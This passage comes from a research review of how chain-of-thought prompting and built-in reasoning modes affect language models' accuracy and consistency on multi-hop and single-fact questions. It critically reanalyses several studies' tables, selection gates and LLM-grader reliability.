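| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 / 87.0 / 86.9 | 68.1 / 68.0 / 63.9 | 71.7 / 72.0 / 64.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 / 87.8 / 87.0 | 73.7 / 72.5 / 70.7 | 72.4 / 72.1 / 65.9 |

Six of the nine models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and all six gained at least 18 points on Bamboogle from either use of the list. They gained 8 to 25 points on Mintaka, a fourth set. On HotpotQA, their scores changed by no more than about five points in either direction.

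Qwen2.5 72B started from about the same score on Bamboogle and HotpotQA, so room for improvement can't explain the contrast. More likely, the model knew the separate facts behind the Bamboogle questions but not those behind the HotpotQA ones. If so, the contrast reflects the same dependence on known facts that Gu and colleagues measured directly.

The prompt with the full list also contained a few worked examples from the same test set, while the direct prompt contained only instructions, so some of the improvement in that column may come from the examples. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because the separate calls mostly produced gains of similar size for the smaller models.

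The list did little to help the three strongest models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one call, its effect on their scores ranged from −8.1 points (Flash on Bamboogle) to +5.0 (Pro on MuSiQue, a set on which every model did poorly). Separate calls usually lowered their scores. GPT-5.1 did worse on five of the six sets, including a drop of 7.8 points on MuSiQue. In separate calls, the model can't see the original question, so it has less context for interpreting a vague sub-question and can't use later clues to notice an earlier mistake.

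The list can change individual answers even when the average change is near zero. Madhwal and colleagues classified the cases where a model's direct answer differed from its answer with the full list. For GPT-5.1, the list corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% of these cases and made a right answer wrong in 17.6%. In the remaining 67.1%, both answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were almost the same, and its individual answers show how the corrections and new errors offset each other.

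One question asked for the difference in career home runs between the baseball player with the highest slugging percentage of 1954 and the first African American in the major leagues. Answering directly, Gemini gave 142. With the list of instructions, it gave 660 for Willie Mays and 141 for Jackie Robinson, then the correct difference of 519. Another question asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. Answering directly, Gemini correctly gave Larry Elmore's, 5 August 1948. With the list, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birthday.

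Madhwal and colleagues suspect that a model in the second situation reached its direct answer by a shortcut, without knowing the intermediate fact. The model may instead have known the artist but recalled the name unreliably, and a single run of each prompt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How often the two methods agree

GPT-5.1 gave the same answer when asked directly as when given the full list of instructions on 64.9% of MuSiQue questions and 93.6% of Mintaka questions, the lowest and highest rates among the six datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement ranged from 11.4% to 37.6%.

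Accuracy and agreement rose together across models and test sets, with correlations of up to 0.98, partly because two correct answers to the same question agree. On Bamboogle, GPT-5.1 was right 84.6% of the time directly and 87.8% with the list, so both methods must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 84.6 + 87.8 − 100 = 72.4% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B has no such guaranteed overlap, because its accuracies of 21.3% and 39.8% add up to less than 100%.

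Qwen2.5 72B gained 26.8 points on Bamboogle from the full list of instructions, but its answers with and without the list agreed on only 40.6% of the questions. The list therefore changed nearly six answers in ten, and many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Madhwal and colleagues have the model decline to answer when the two methods disagree.

### When "direct" is not direct

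GPT-5.1 gained 32 points from written steps in *Omanic* but about zero in the tests by Madhwal and colleagues. The questions differ, but the reasoning effort setting probably explains more of the gap. Madhwal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reasoning at medium effort even under the direct prompt. Gu and colleagues report no effort setting for the model in *Omanic*, and OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.1*, lists the default as "none". If they kept the default, the model answered the direct prompt without reasoning first, which is consistent with its average reply of 12 tokens.

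The same goes for GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's strongest models of early 2026. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, gives "none" (built-in reasoning off) as the default setting for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. It advises developers who keep that setting to encourage the model to "think" or to outline its steps before answering.

The two Gemini models in Madhwal and colleagues' comparison probably reasoned as well. Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* states that developers can't disable thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that 2.5 Flash adjusts the amount of thinking automatically unless they set a limit. So for all three of the strongest models, the comparison was most likely between reasoning freely and following a prescribed list of reasoning steps.

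Madhwal and colleagues propose that strong models have internalised the reasoning chains and no longer need step-by-step instructions. Their data fit equally well with the more modest explanation that the models were already writing out steps that the user couldn't see. The result shows that a strong model usually doesn't need to be given a list of sub-questions, but not that it can do without reasoning.

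In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the effect of the instruction separately from the effect of reasoning. They gave closed-book trivia and search-engine questions to four models that reason by default. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by 0.8 points on average. When they forced the three open models to leave the reasoning section empty, recall fell by 6.9 points on average, so nearly all of the benefit came from the reasoning rather than the instruction. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of the trivia questions with no reasoning, 60.1% with its usual reasoning and 61.2% with the added instruction.

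Most of these questions require only a single fact, so they reveal little about how well models combine facts. They do show that the instruction has little effect once a model reasons without being told to. The weakest of the four models, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 11.8% to 12.7% to 12.8% on the same trivia questions. It had so few of the answers stored that there was almost nothing to retrieve by reasoning.

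A year earlier, *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division. The instruction brought reasoning models only marginal gains and made them take 20–80% longer. Models that don't reason by default improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Meincke and colleagues warn that this variability can reduce the number of questions a model gets right every time, even as its average score rises.

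### Finding the right split

Madhwal and colleagues gave every model a correct list of sub-questions, whereas a model told only to "think step by step" has to write its own. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested both approaches on the same questions.

Meng and colleagues mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained the two documents the model needed, so it didn't have to recall anything. The task was difficult because the documents could be in different languages. For one question, the model had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she was Chief of Protocol of the United States. Meng and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without all the documents, which rules out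 the easiest shortcuts.

Meng and colleagues then counted the two-hop questions that Gemma got wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly. These made up 18% of the errors when the question and both documents were in Chinese, the highest share, and 5–11% when languages were mixed. These percentages aren't comparable to the compositionality gaps of 40% and more reported for other models, because they are shares of all wrong answers, including those where Gemma failed one of the steps.

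On these failures, "think step by step" helped only partly. A three-stage procedure was far more effective. Gemma first answered the question about the bridge entity, then the second sub-question with that answer filled in, and finally the original question with both sub-questions and its own answers included in the prompt. Its score, based on the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer, rose from 7.16% with the ordinary prompt to 39.77% with the sub-questions.

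That jump may overstate the benefit, because Meng and colleagues picked these cases for the ordinary prompt's failure on them, and almost any change of prompt would have looked like an improvement. This selection affects the comparison between the two new prompts less, and the sub-questions also beat the plain instruction on the full set of questions.

The score stopped at 40%, however, which is odd because Gemma had already answered the second sub-question correctly in all these cases, and that answer is also the answer to the whole question. Giving Gemma the true intermediate answers made little further difference. Exact-word scoring may partly explain the low score, since it gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong language.

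The model's own steps work less well than the ones it was given, and Meng and colleagues suggest this may be because those steps don't follow the structure of the question. They call their three-stage procedure a diagnostic upper bound rather than a method for everyday use, because someone has to know the right sub-questions beforehand.

Models differ in how often they find the steps on their own. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write lists of steps for 120 of their questions, and 103 of the lists were valid. The rest, about one in seven, would have misled the model. They expect weaker models, which gained most from a correct list, to write valid lists less often.

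Explicitly splitting a question can also lower accuracy, because models can sometimes answer correctly without naming the bridge. In the multilingual tests with Chinese questions, Gemma failed the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it got the whole question right. It was still using the first document in cases like these, since its accuracy dropped sharply when Meng and colleagues added distracting documents on similar topics. The model had apparently used the bridge without being able to name it, so making it name the bridge first could turn some of those right answers into wrong ones, as the list did with *The Savage Frontier*.

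A step-by-step instruction therefore helps when the model knows the component facts, doesn't already reason unprompted, and splits the question correctly. The smaller models on HotpotQA probably didn't know the facts, GPT-5.1 at medium effort already reasoned unprompted, and Gemma, given only the plain instruction, seems often to have split the question incorrectly. Whether a model reasons unprompted depends as much on its settings as on the model itself. GPT-5.4 doesn't by default, but does once a developer raises its reasoning effort.

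## What happened when one instruction was tested on single facts and on their combination?

The experiments so far measured how written steps change the answers to composed questions. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues gave a model the same step-by-step instruction for composed questions and for the single facts behind them. With the instruction, the model failed less often at combining facts it could recall, but it recalled fewer facts reliably. The instruction also changed which questions counted towards the result, so the experiment doesn't quite establish a trade-off between reasoning and recall, although the results look like one.

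### Ranking four events

The test set, D4v2, starts from 79 dated facts, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. Each fact has four differently worded test questions, 316 in all. A program combined the facts into 390 composed questions. Some ask which of two events came first. Others ask the model to rank several events, pick out those before or after a reference event, or find the one that falls within an interval. The depth of the composed questions ranges from two to eleven.

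One question asks the model to rank four events from earliest to latest: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of World War I. It counts only if the model passes two checks, which Yu and colleagues call gates:

1. The model must date each event correctly in all four wordings, which takes 16 correct answers. If it dates penicillin to 1928 three times and to 1935 once, that fact is unstable, and every composed question that uses it drops out.
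2. The model must also answer each of the four sub-questions correctly on its own, in the form that fits the composed question.

Only then does the ranking itself matter. The correct order is telephone (1876), end of the war (1918), penicillin (1928), moon landing (1969). The other 23 possible orders are all failures, even those that only swap two neighbouring events. Residual composition failure at depth d is

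R(d) = |E_d| ÷ |G_d|

where G_d is the set of questions at that depth that passed both gates, E_d is the set of those that the model still got wrong, and the vertical bars stand for the number of questions in a set. If 53 questions pass and the model gets 37 of them wrong, R is 37 ÷ 53 = 69.8%.

Using only the second gate gives the older compositionality gap. Adding the first gate removed 15–44% of the questions that had passed the second and lowered the models' overall failure rates by 2.5–9.8 points. Unreliable recall therefore explains some, but not most, of the failures in the older measure. The gates also exclude facts that a model never learned. On 31 events from November 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended, stability was 7–33%, and no composed question passed the gates.

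The gates seem to leave out the reference events. To say which events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta, a model needs the date of the signing as well as the dates of the candidate events. But the test set has 2,490 sub-questions, which is exactly enough to cover the candidates alone. If nothing else checks the reference events, some failures counted as composition failures may happen because the model doesn't know the reference event's date.

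The paper's title comes from a comparison between models. Three of them had almost the same stability, 88–90%, but very different failure rates on pairs of events. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 gate-passing questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19.

### Better at combining, worse at recalling

Yu and colleagues tested the instruction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In the step-by-step prompt, they told the model to identify each relevant fact, then reason about how the facts relate, and finally combine them. They used greedy decoding and raised the reply limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens to leave room for the steps.

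Atomic stability fell from 89.9% to 79.7%. The table shows how residual failure changed. The number of failures can be calculated from the percentages and the number of gate-passing questions in the paper. The researchers group depth 7 with depth 4, depth 9 with depth 6, and depth 11 with depth 8.

| Depth | Failures, baseline prompt | Failures, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 25 (12.0%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
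| 4 | 37 of 53 (69.8%) | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |
| 6 | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |
| 8 | 30 of 37 (81.1%) | 5 of 9 (55.6%) |

The paper's text gives the overall step-by-step rate as 43.2%, or 32 of 74 questions, while the table adds up to 29 of 69, or 42.0%. That discrepancy is harmless, but the one in the baseline is a bigger problem. The text gives the baseline as roughly 70–75%, while the table adds up to 100 of 153, or 65.4%. The baseline reaches the seventies only without the easy pairs at depth 2, and leaving them out also raises the step-by-step rate to 50.9%. Either way, the fall is about 23–25 points, not the 30 or so that the text implies.

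The failure rate at depth 8 is based on five failures in nine questions, so one more wrong answer would have raised it by 11 points. Its standard 95% confidence interval is 21% to 86%, which includes the baseline's 81%.

### 153 questions become 69

At depth 4, the failure rate fell by 30 points, but the first rate was measured on 53 questions and the second on 28. Across all depths, the number of questions that passed the gate fell from 153 to 69. A modest loss of stability can cause a drop this large because the questions share facts. The 2,490 sub-questions draw on 79 facts, so an average fact appears in about 32 composed questions, and all of them drop out when that fact becomes unstable.

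The questions that drop out are probably mostly ones the model used to get wrong. If the model gets a date wrong under a new instruction, its answer for that date was presumably unreliable before, and an unreliable date is also more likely to cause a wrong ranking. Losing these questions lowers the failure rate even if no composed answer improves, whereas losing questions at random would leave the rate about the same.

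Questions dropping out of the count could explain much of the fall in the failure rate. At depth 4, the model got 16 questions right and 37 wrong under the baseline prompt. If its composed answers stayed the same under the new prompt but 25 of the questions it got wrong dropped out, 12 of the remaining 28 would be wrong, a failure rate of 42.9%, compared with the measured 39.3%. This is the most extreme case possible, and real losses would be unlikely to fall only on wrong answers. At depth 6, a less extreme loss would be enough. If 19 of the 30 wrong answers and 3 of the 8 right ones dropped out, the failure rate would match the measured 68.8% without any answer changing.

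Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows how such a rate can mislead. The test used Korean questions about social groups that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share among the questions the model did answer rose from 86% to 93%, which could make the model seem more prejudiced. Only 11 of the 535 were on questions where the model had abstained before. The training had mostly taught the model to abstain, and the questions it still answered were the ones where it had already given stereotyped answers.

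There is also an exact expression for the size of the distortion. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived it for tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Some researchers score such tests only on questions that the model answered correctly. In one run with 1,000 arithmetic tasks, that restriction raised the score by 7.4 points. The same algebra applies to composed questions. Let S be 1 if a question passes the gates and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the composed answer is right. Then

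P(C = 1 given S = 1) − P(C = 1) = Cov(S, C) ÷ P(S = 1)

The left side is the gap, or how much accuracy on gate-passing questions exceeds accuracy on all questions. The covariance, Cov(S, C), is positive if correct answers are more common on questions with stable facts. P(S = 1) was 39% under the baseline prompt (153 of 390 questions passed) and 18% under the step-by-step prompt. If the covariance had stayed the same, that drop alone would have more than doubled the gap and so lowered residual failure.

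Selection could also have the opposite effect. Ranking questions were the hardest for all four models, while the longest questions, which are most likely to contain an unstable fact, all ask about intervals. If those long questions dropped out first, the remaining questions would be harder on average.

### Stable and correct

Counting the questions where the facts were stable and the composed answer was correct avoids the problem of the changing set of questions. Yu and colleagues don't report this count, but it can be calculated from their table. It was 22 + 16 + 8 + 7 = 53 under the baseline prompt and 14 + 17 + 5 + 4 = 40 under the step-by-step prompt, so by this measure the instruction made results worse overall.

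A simple model shows why, and also when the balance could tip the other way. Let r be the atomic stability and f the residual failure under the baseline prompt, and let r′ and f′ be the same quantities under the step-by-step prompt. If facts are stable or unstable independently of each other, all k facts in a question are stable with probability r^k. The chance that the facts are stable and the answer is right is then r^k × (1 − f). The instruction raises it only if

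(r′ ÷ r)^k × (1 − f′) ÷ (1 − f) > 1

The first factor is the loss from less stable facts, which compounds with depth, and the second is the gain from better composition. At depth 4, the first factor is (0.797 ÷ 0.899)^4 = 0.62. The second is 2.01, because the share of right answers among gate-passing questions rose from 30.2% to 60.7%. Their product is 1.24. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the actual counts.

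| Depth | Change from stability | Change from composition | Product | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 14 ÷ 22 = 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 17 ÷ 16 = 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 2.35 | 0.90 | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 |

The instruction helps only at depth 4 according to both the formula and the counts, and the actual gain there is one question. At depth 2, the model already combined the facts well, so there was no gain to offset the loss of stability. At depth 8, the share of right answers more than doubled, but it needed to rise by a factor of 2.6 to offset that loss.

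The counted ratios are lower than the formula predicts at every depth. Grouping is part of the reason, because the row for depth 8 includes questions with eleven facts, and each unstable fact affects those questions more. The two stability percentages may also understate the true loss.

Even the one-question gain at depth 4 depends on the baseline. In a comparison with models they had trained further, Yu and colleagues report 66 gate-passing questions at depth 4, instead of 53, for the same model without further training, and a failure rate of 66.7%. That makes 22 right answers, so the step-by-step prompt's 17 would be a loss. With the larger baseline counts at depths 6 and 8 as well, the step-by-step prompt lowers the total number of right answers from 63 to 40.

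However, the count of stable and correct answers is a strict standard. A composed question can drop out because one of its facts became unstable, even if the model still answers the question correctly. The fall from 53 to 40 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered fewer composed questions correctly.

### Was the loss of stability ten points?

The two stability figures may not measure the same thing. According to Yu and colleagues, the 89.9% in their main table is a rate per test question, while the 79.7% is the share of facts that were stable (63 of 79). A fact counts as stable only if the model gets all four of its test questions right, which is a harder standard to meet.

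The other figures in the main table support this reading. Qwen3-8B's stability of 87.7% matches 277 of 316 test questions, but no whole number of the 79 facts gives that percentage. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 89.9% would be 284 of 316 questions, which leaves 32 wrong answers. The share of stable facts would be 89.9% (71 of 79) if those answers all belonged to the same eight facts, but only 59.5% (47 of 79) if they belonged to 32 different facts. So on these percentages alone, the share of stable facts could have fallen by ten points or risen by twenty.

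The gate results are better evidence that the stability of single facts fell. Of the 30 questions about pairs of events, 25 passed the gate under the baseline prompt and 16 under the step-by-step prompt. If the facts were independent, the stability of a single fact would be about 91% under the baseline prompt (the square root of 25 ÷ 30) and 73% under the step-by-step prompt. Thirty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but fewer questions passed under the step-by-step prompt at every depth, which would be hard to explain if single facts had become more stable.

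The same 79 facts appear at all four depths, though, so the four results are not independent confirmations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a reading test where many questions refer to the same passage. The correct standard error was three times the one that treats every question as independent. In D4v2, the questions share facts instead of passages, and a few facts that became unstable could account for most of the lost questions.

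### The grader and the answer key

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer against the answer key. To check its grading, one of the researchers graded 300 answers by hand without seeing Gemini's grades. The researcher's grades imply that 38 of 75 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right. Gemini had accepted only nine of those 38, along with two wrong answers.

Gemini marked only a quarter of the correct answers in the sample as correct. Its rate must have been higher across the whole experiment, because it accepted about 90% of the model's answers on single facts. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, such as replies with sound reasoning but a final answer that differed from the key. Gemini's misses must be concentrated in such cases, or in composed questions, where answers are longer and vary more in form.

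Yu and colleagues argue that a grader which misses right answers makes their failure rates upper bounds. This is reasonable for one rate considered alone. It doesn't help with a difference between two prompts, because the grader may miss more right answers under one prompt than under the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between true accuracy θ and the share of answers p that a grader accepts:

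p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the probability that the grader accepts a right answer, and q₀ is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Suppose the model's true accuracy at depth 4 were 65% with both prompts, and the grader never accepted a wrong answer. If the grader accepted 46% of the right answers after brief reasoning and 93% after step-by-step reasoning, the measured accuracies would be 30% and 60%, almost exactly the rates in the study. There is no evidence that Gemini's errors differed this much between prompts, but the researchers report no separate check of its grades for the step-by-step answers. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by 0.3 points, but the raw grades put the better model 4.6 points behind.

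*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for the true accuracy θ, using error rates from a hand-graded sample. With the sample's rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (q₁ = 0.237 and q₀ = 0.946), the baseline's measured 30.2% at depth 4 gives an impossible true accuracy of 136%. A correction would need a new hand-graded sample of ordinary answers to composed questions, drawn separately for each prompt.

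Even a perfect grader would depend on the answer key, and some of the published examples cast doubt on the key. One D4v2 question is which of four events took place between the end of World War I and the moon landing. By design, only one option should fall within the interval, but both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis do. In a related set of questions generated by Gemini, one question is what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. A model correctly answered Yuri Gagarin's flight of 1961, but the researchers list this as a composition failure because the key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. They acknowledge "mild noise" in that set and use it only as a robustness check.

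A more serious inconsistency affects a test in which they supplied all the facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still failed 88.9% of the questions that passed the gate, so they conclude that the difficulty lies in assembling facts, not in recalling them. But the same results put its accuracy on one type of spatial question at 97.0%, or 32 of 33, which means only one wrong answer, yet the table lists 11 failures among the 12 questions that passed the gate. The two figures can't both be right, and the conclusion shouldn't rest on either until someone has rechecked the scoring.

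### The baseline prompt asked for reasoning too

The appendix compares reasoning of different lengths and structures. The baseline prompt already told the model to write one to four sentences of reasoning before its answer, so we can infer little from the results about how well the model would have done answering directly.

Yu and colleagues partly filled this gap with a separate test of prompt formats. They took 122 composed questions whose facts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct consistently recalled and asked each in three formats. All three let the model answer that the evidence was insufficient.

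| Format | Correct | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, then a tagged answer | 26.2% | 3.3% | 27% |
| Tagged answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 26% |
| Plain text, no request for reasoning | 15.6% | 45.9% | 29% |

The last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from the other two. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points over the tagged answer alone. The gain seems to come entirely from the model answering more questions, because it was right about equally often in every format on the questions it answered. This comparison has the same weakness as the failure rates above, since the model's abstentions determined which questions were counted. If it abstained mainly on the hardest questions, brief reasoning led it to answer harder questions with no loss of accuracy, which would be a real benefit.

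The format also changed the model's answers. The two tagged formats produced the same final answer on 32% of the questions, and all three formats agreed on 19.7%. The model abstained on 4 questions in the first tagged format and 31 in the second, so abstentions can account for at most 35 of the 83 disagreements between them. On at least 48 questions, the model gave two different answers.

This instability matters because the gates require each single fact to survive four rewordings but accept the composed answer from a single prompt. Few of the model's composed answers, correct or not, would count as stable by the standard the researchers apply to single facts. The two formats without reasoning agreed more often (58.2% of the time), partly because the model often abstained in both.

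### Thinking mode

Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, showed the same pattern. With thinking mode on and a limit of about 16,000 thinking tokens, its atomic stability fell from 87.7% to 82.3%. Its residual failure on gate-passing questions also fell, from 56.8% to 28.6% at depth 4 and from 92.3% to 23.1% at depth 8.

Yu and colleagues also followed individual questions in this test. Thinking corrected 13 of 18 earlier failures at depth 4, 7 of 10 at depth 6 and 3 of 4 at depth 8, or 23 of 32 in all. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two rates, because selection can't explain a question going from wrong to right. But the comparison is incomplete, since they don't say how many right answers became wrong.

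Some of the failures at depth 8 must be new, because a rate of 23.1% means at least 3 failures in 13 questions, and only one of the four earlier failures was still wrong. The new failures were on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, or that passed the gates only when it was thinking.

Thinking helped more with some types of question than others. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B failed 4.0% of the ranking questions, which had been the hardest, but still failed 53.1% of those that ask what happened before or after a reference event. The researchers suggest that some chain structures remain difficult even with long reasoning. Flaws in the answer key could also be part of the explanation. Their example of a before-or-after question asks which of four events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta, but both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did.

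The fall in stability may partly reflect the decoding method. Qwen, the model's developer, warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. A model that repeats itself endlessly would fail to give even a date it otherwise gives reliably. The paper lists greedy decoding as its general setting and mentions no exception for this test.

The gain on rankings has independent support. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) also had models order events whose dates the models had first given correctly. GPT-4.1, without a reasoning mode, ordered two events correctly every time, but five events only 45% of the time and ten events 10% of the time. Most of its errors were small, and in the lists of five it put about 94% of all pairs in the right order. This matters for D4v2, where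 one swapped pair makes the whole ranking a failure. GPT-5 made no ordering errors at any list length with medium or high reasoning effort, but at low effort its accuracy still fell as the lists grew. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman checked each date only once, before the ordering began, so their results don't show whether reasoning also made the dates less stable.

### The same questions under both prompts

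Asking the same composed questions under both prompts and comparing the answers one by one solves the selection problem. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, fixed or broken. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Accuracy rises by (8 − 1) ÷ 20 = 35 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, ignores the 11 problems on which the methods agree and uses only the nine on which they differ. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time.

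Yu and colleagues ran all 390 questions under both prompts, so they should have the data for this comparison. The published totals only limit what it could show. Suppose the 28 questions that passed the gates at depth 4 under the step-by-step prompt were all among the 53 that passed under the baseline prompt. The model got 17 of the 28 right with steps. It could have got anywhere from none to 16 of them right with the baseline prompt, so the instruction gained between 1 and 17 questions. On the same assumption, the range is from three lost to five gained at depth 6 and from three lost to four gained at depth 8, so the totals guarantee an improvement only at depth 4.

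The questions that dropped out matter just as much. Under the same assumption, 84 of the original 153 questions passed the gates only with the baseline prompt. The model answered 53 of the 153 correctly with that prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, it answered 40 of the remaining 69 correctly, so it would need to get 13 of the 84 right, or about 15%, to match the baseline. If it got more than 13 right, step-by-step reasoning gave more correct composed answers despite making the single facts less stable, whereas a lower score would mean that the lost stability had carried over into the composed answers and cancelled the gain.

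## Does step-by-step reasoning make answers to single facts more or less stable?

Yu and colleagues found that reasoning made single facts less stable, but they tested only 79 dates and two small models. Other researchers, some using much stronger models, have measured stability on thousands of questions. Reasoning made answers more stable in some of their experiments and less stable in others. Training may explain the difference, since reasoning might make answers more stable in models that learned to reason and less stable in models that only follow a prompt. A good part of the evidence fits this explanation, but several results contradict it.

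### Right once, or right eight times out of eight

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact has four closed-book questions. For this fact, two ask for the bassist in different words, and two ask for the band.

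Every model answered every question eight times without reasoning and eight times with it, at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness enters an answer, with 0 meaning greedy decoding and 1 meaning ordinary random sampling. The Gemini and GPT-5 models reasoned in their built-in thinking modes. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 have no such mode, so the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting instead.

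Eight answers per question can show whether reasoning improves availability, which Calderon and colleagues define as the ability to find a fact at least sometimes, or robustness, the ability to find it nearly every time. If a model never names the venue of Oasis's first gig in eight direct answers but names it twice in eight answers with reasoning, the fact has become available, but someone who asks once will still usually get a wrong answer.

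They measure both with one curve. For each share p, it gives the percentage of questions that the model would probably answer correctly in at least that share of its attempts. If a model got k of its eight answers right, they take k ÷ 8 as its chance of success, written p̂, and calculate the probability that a new set of eight answers would include at least m right ones, where m is 8 × p rounded up:

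P(K ≥ m) = the sum, for j from m to 8, of C(8, j) × p̂^j × (1 − p̂)^(8 − j)

K is the number of right answers in the new set, and C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of eight. The question counts at p if this probability is above 0.5. If six of the eight actual answers were right, a new set has a 68% chance of at least six right answers and a 37% chance of at least seven, so the question counts at p = 6/8 but not at 7/8. The same pattern holds for any number of right answers, so a question counts at p if at least a share p of its eight actual answers were right.

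A question with k right answers counts at exactly k of the eight steps on the curve, so the curve's average height is the model's accuracy. If reasoning raises one end of the curve and lowers the other, it has spread the right answers differently over the questions. For example, a model might answer one question correctly in all eight tries and another in none. With reasoning, it might get the first right six times and the second twice. Its accuracy is still 50%, but it now answers both questions correctly at least some of the time and neither every time.

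Reasoning raised the low end of the curve for every model that Calderon and colleagues plotted, but its effect on the high end varied by model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, reasoning raised the whole curve, so these models found more facts and found more of them reliably. For the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the high end, as in the example with two questions. GPT-4.1 gained modestly at both ends. The paper charts the curves without listing their values, so the exact size of Gemma's loss is unclear.

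The paper does give figures for a stricter standard, close to Yu and colleagues' atomic stability. By this standard, a model "knows" a fact if it answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5 knew 61.8% of the facts, Gemini 3 Pro 72.4% and Gemma 3 27B 36.8%. With reasoning included, the figures rise to 84.1%, 87.7% and 45.8%.

These increases don't show whether reasoning reduces stability, because the higher figures count facts that a model recalls in at least one mode. A fact still counts if Gemma recalls it when answering directly but not when reasoning. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that models do lose some facts this way, and that the totals slightly overstate what a model recalls with thinking on. The table doesn't include the share of facts that each model recalls while reasoning, which would be the right figure to compare with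 atomic stability.

### The same question in other words

Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. But Faghih and colleagues found that models often change their answers when a question is reworded. The two findings are compatible because a test of overall performance can't detect changes that cancel out. For example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote over the rewordings, yet the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

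That 23.1% is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording but only 25.0% in every wording. So for about a quarter of the questions, whether it was right depended on the wording.

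To test the effect of reasoning, they ran six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on. Averaged over four test sets, thinking improved both accuracy and consistency, but two of those sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems), are mathematical. The table gives each set's mismatch rate in percent, first with thinking off and then on.

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
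|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

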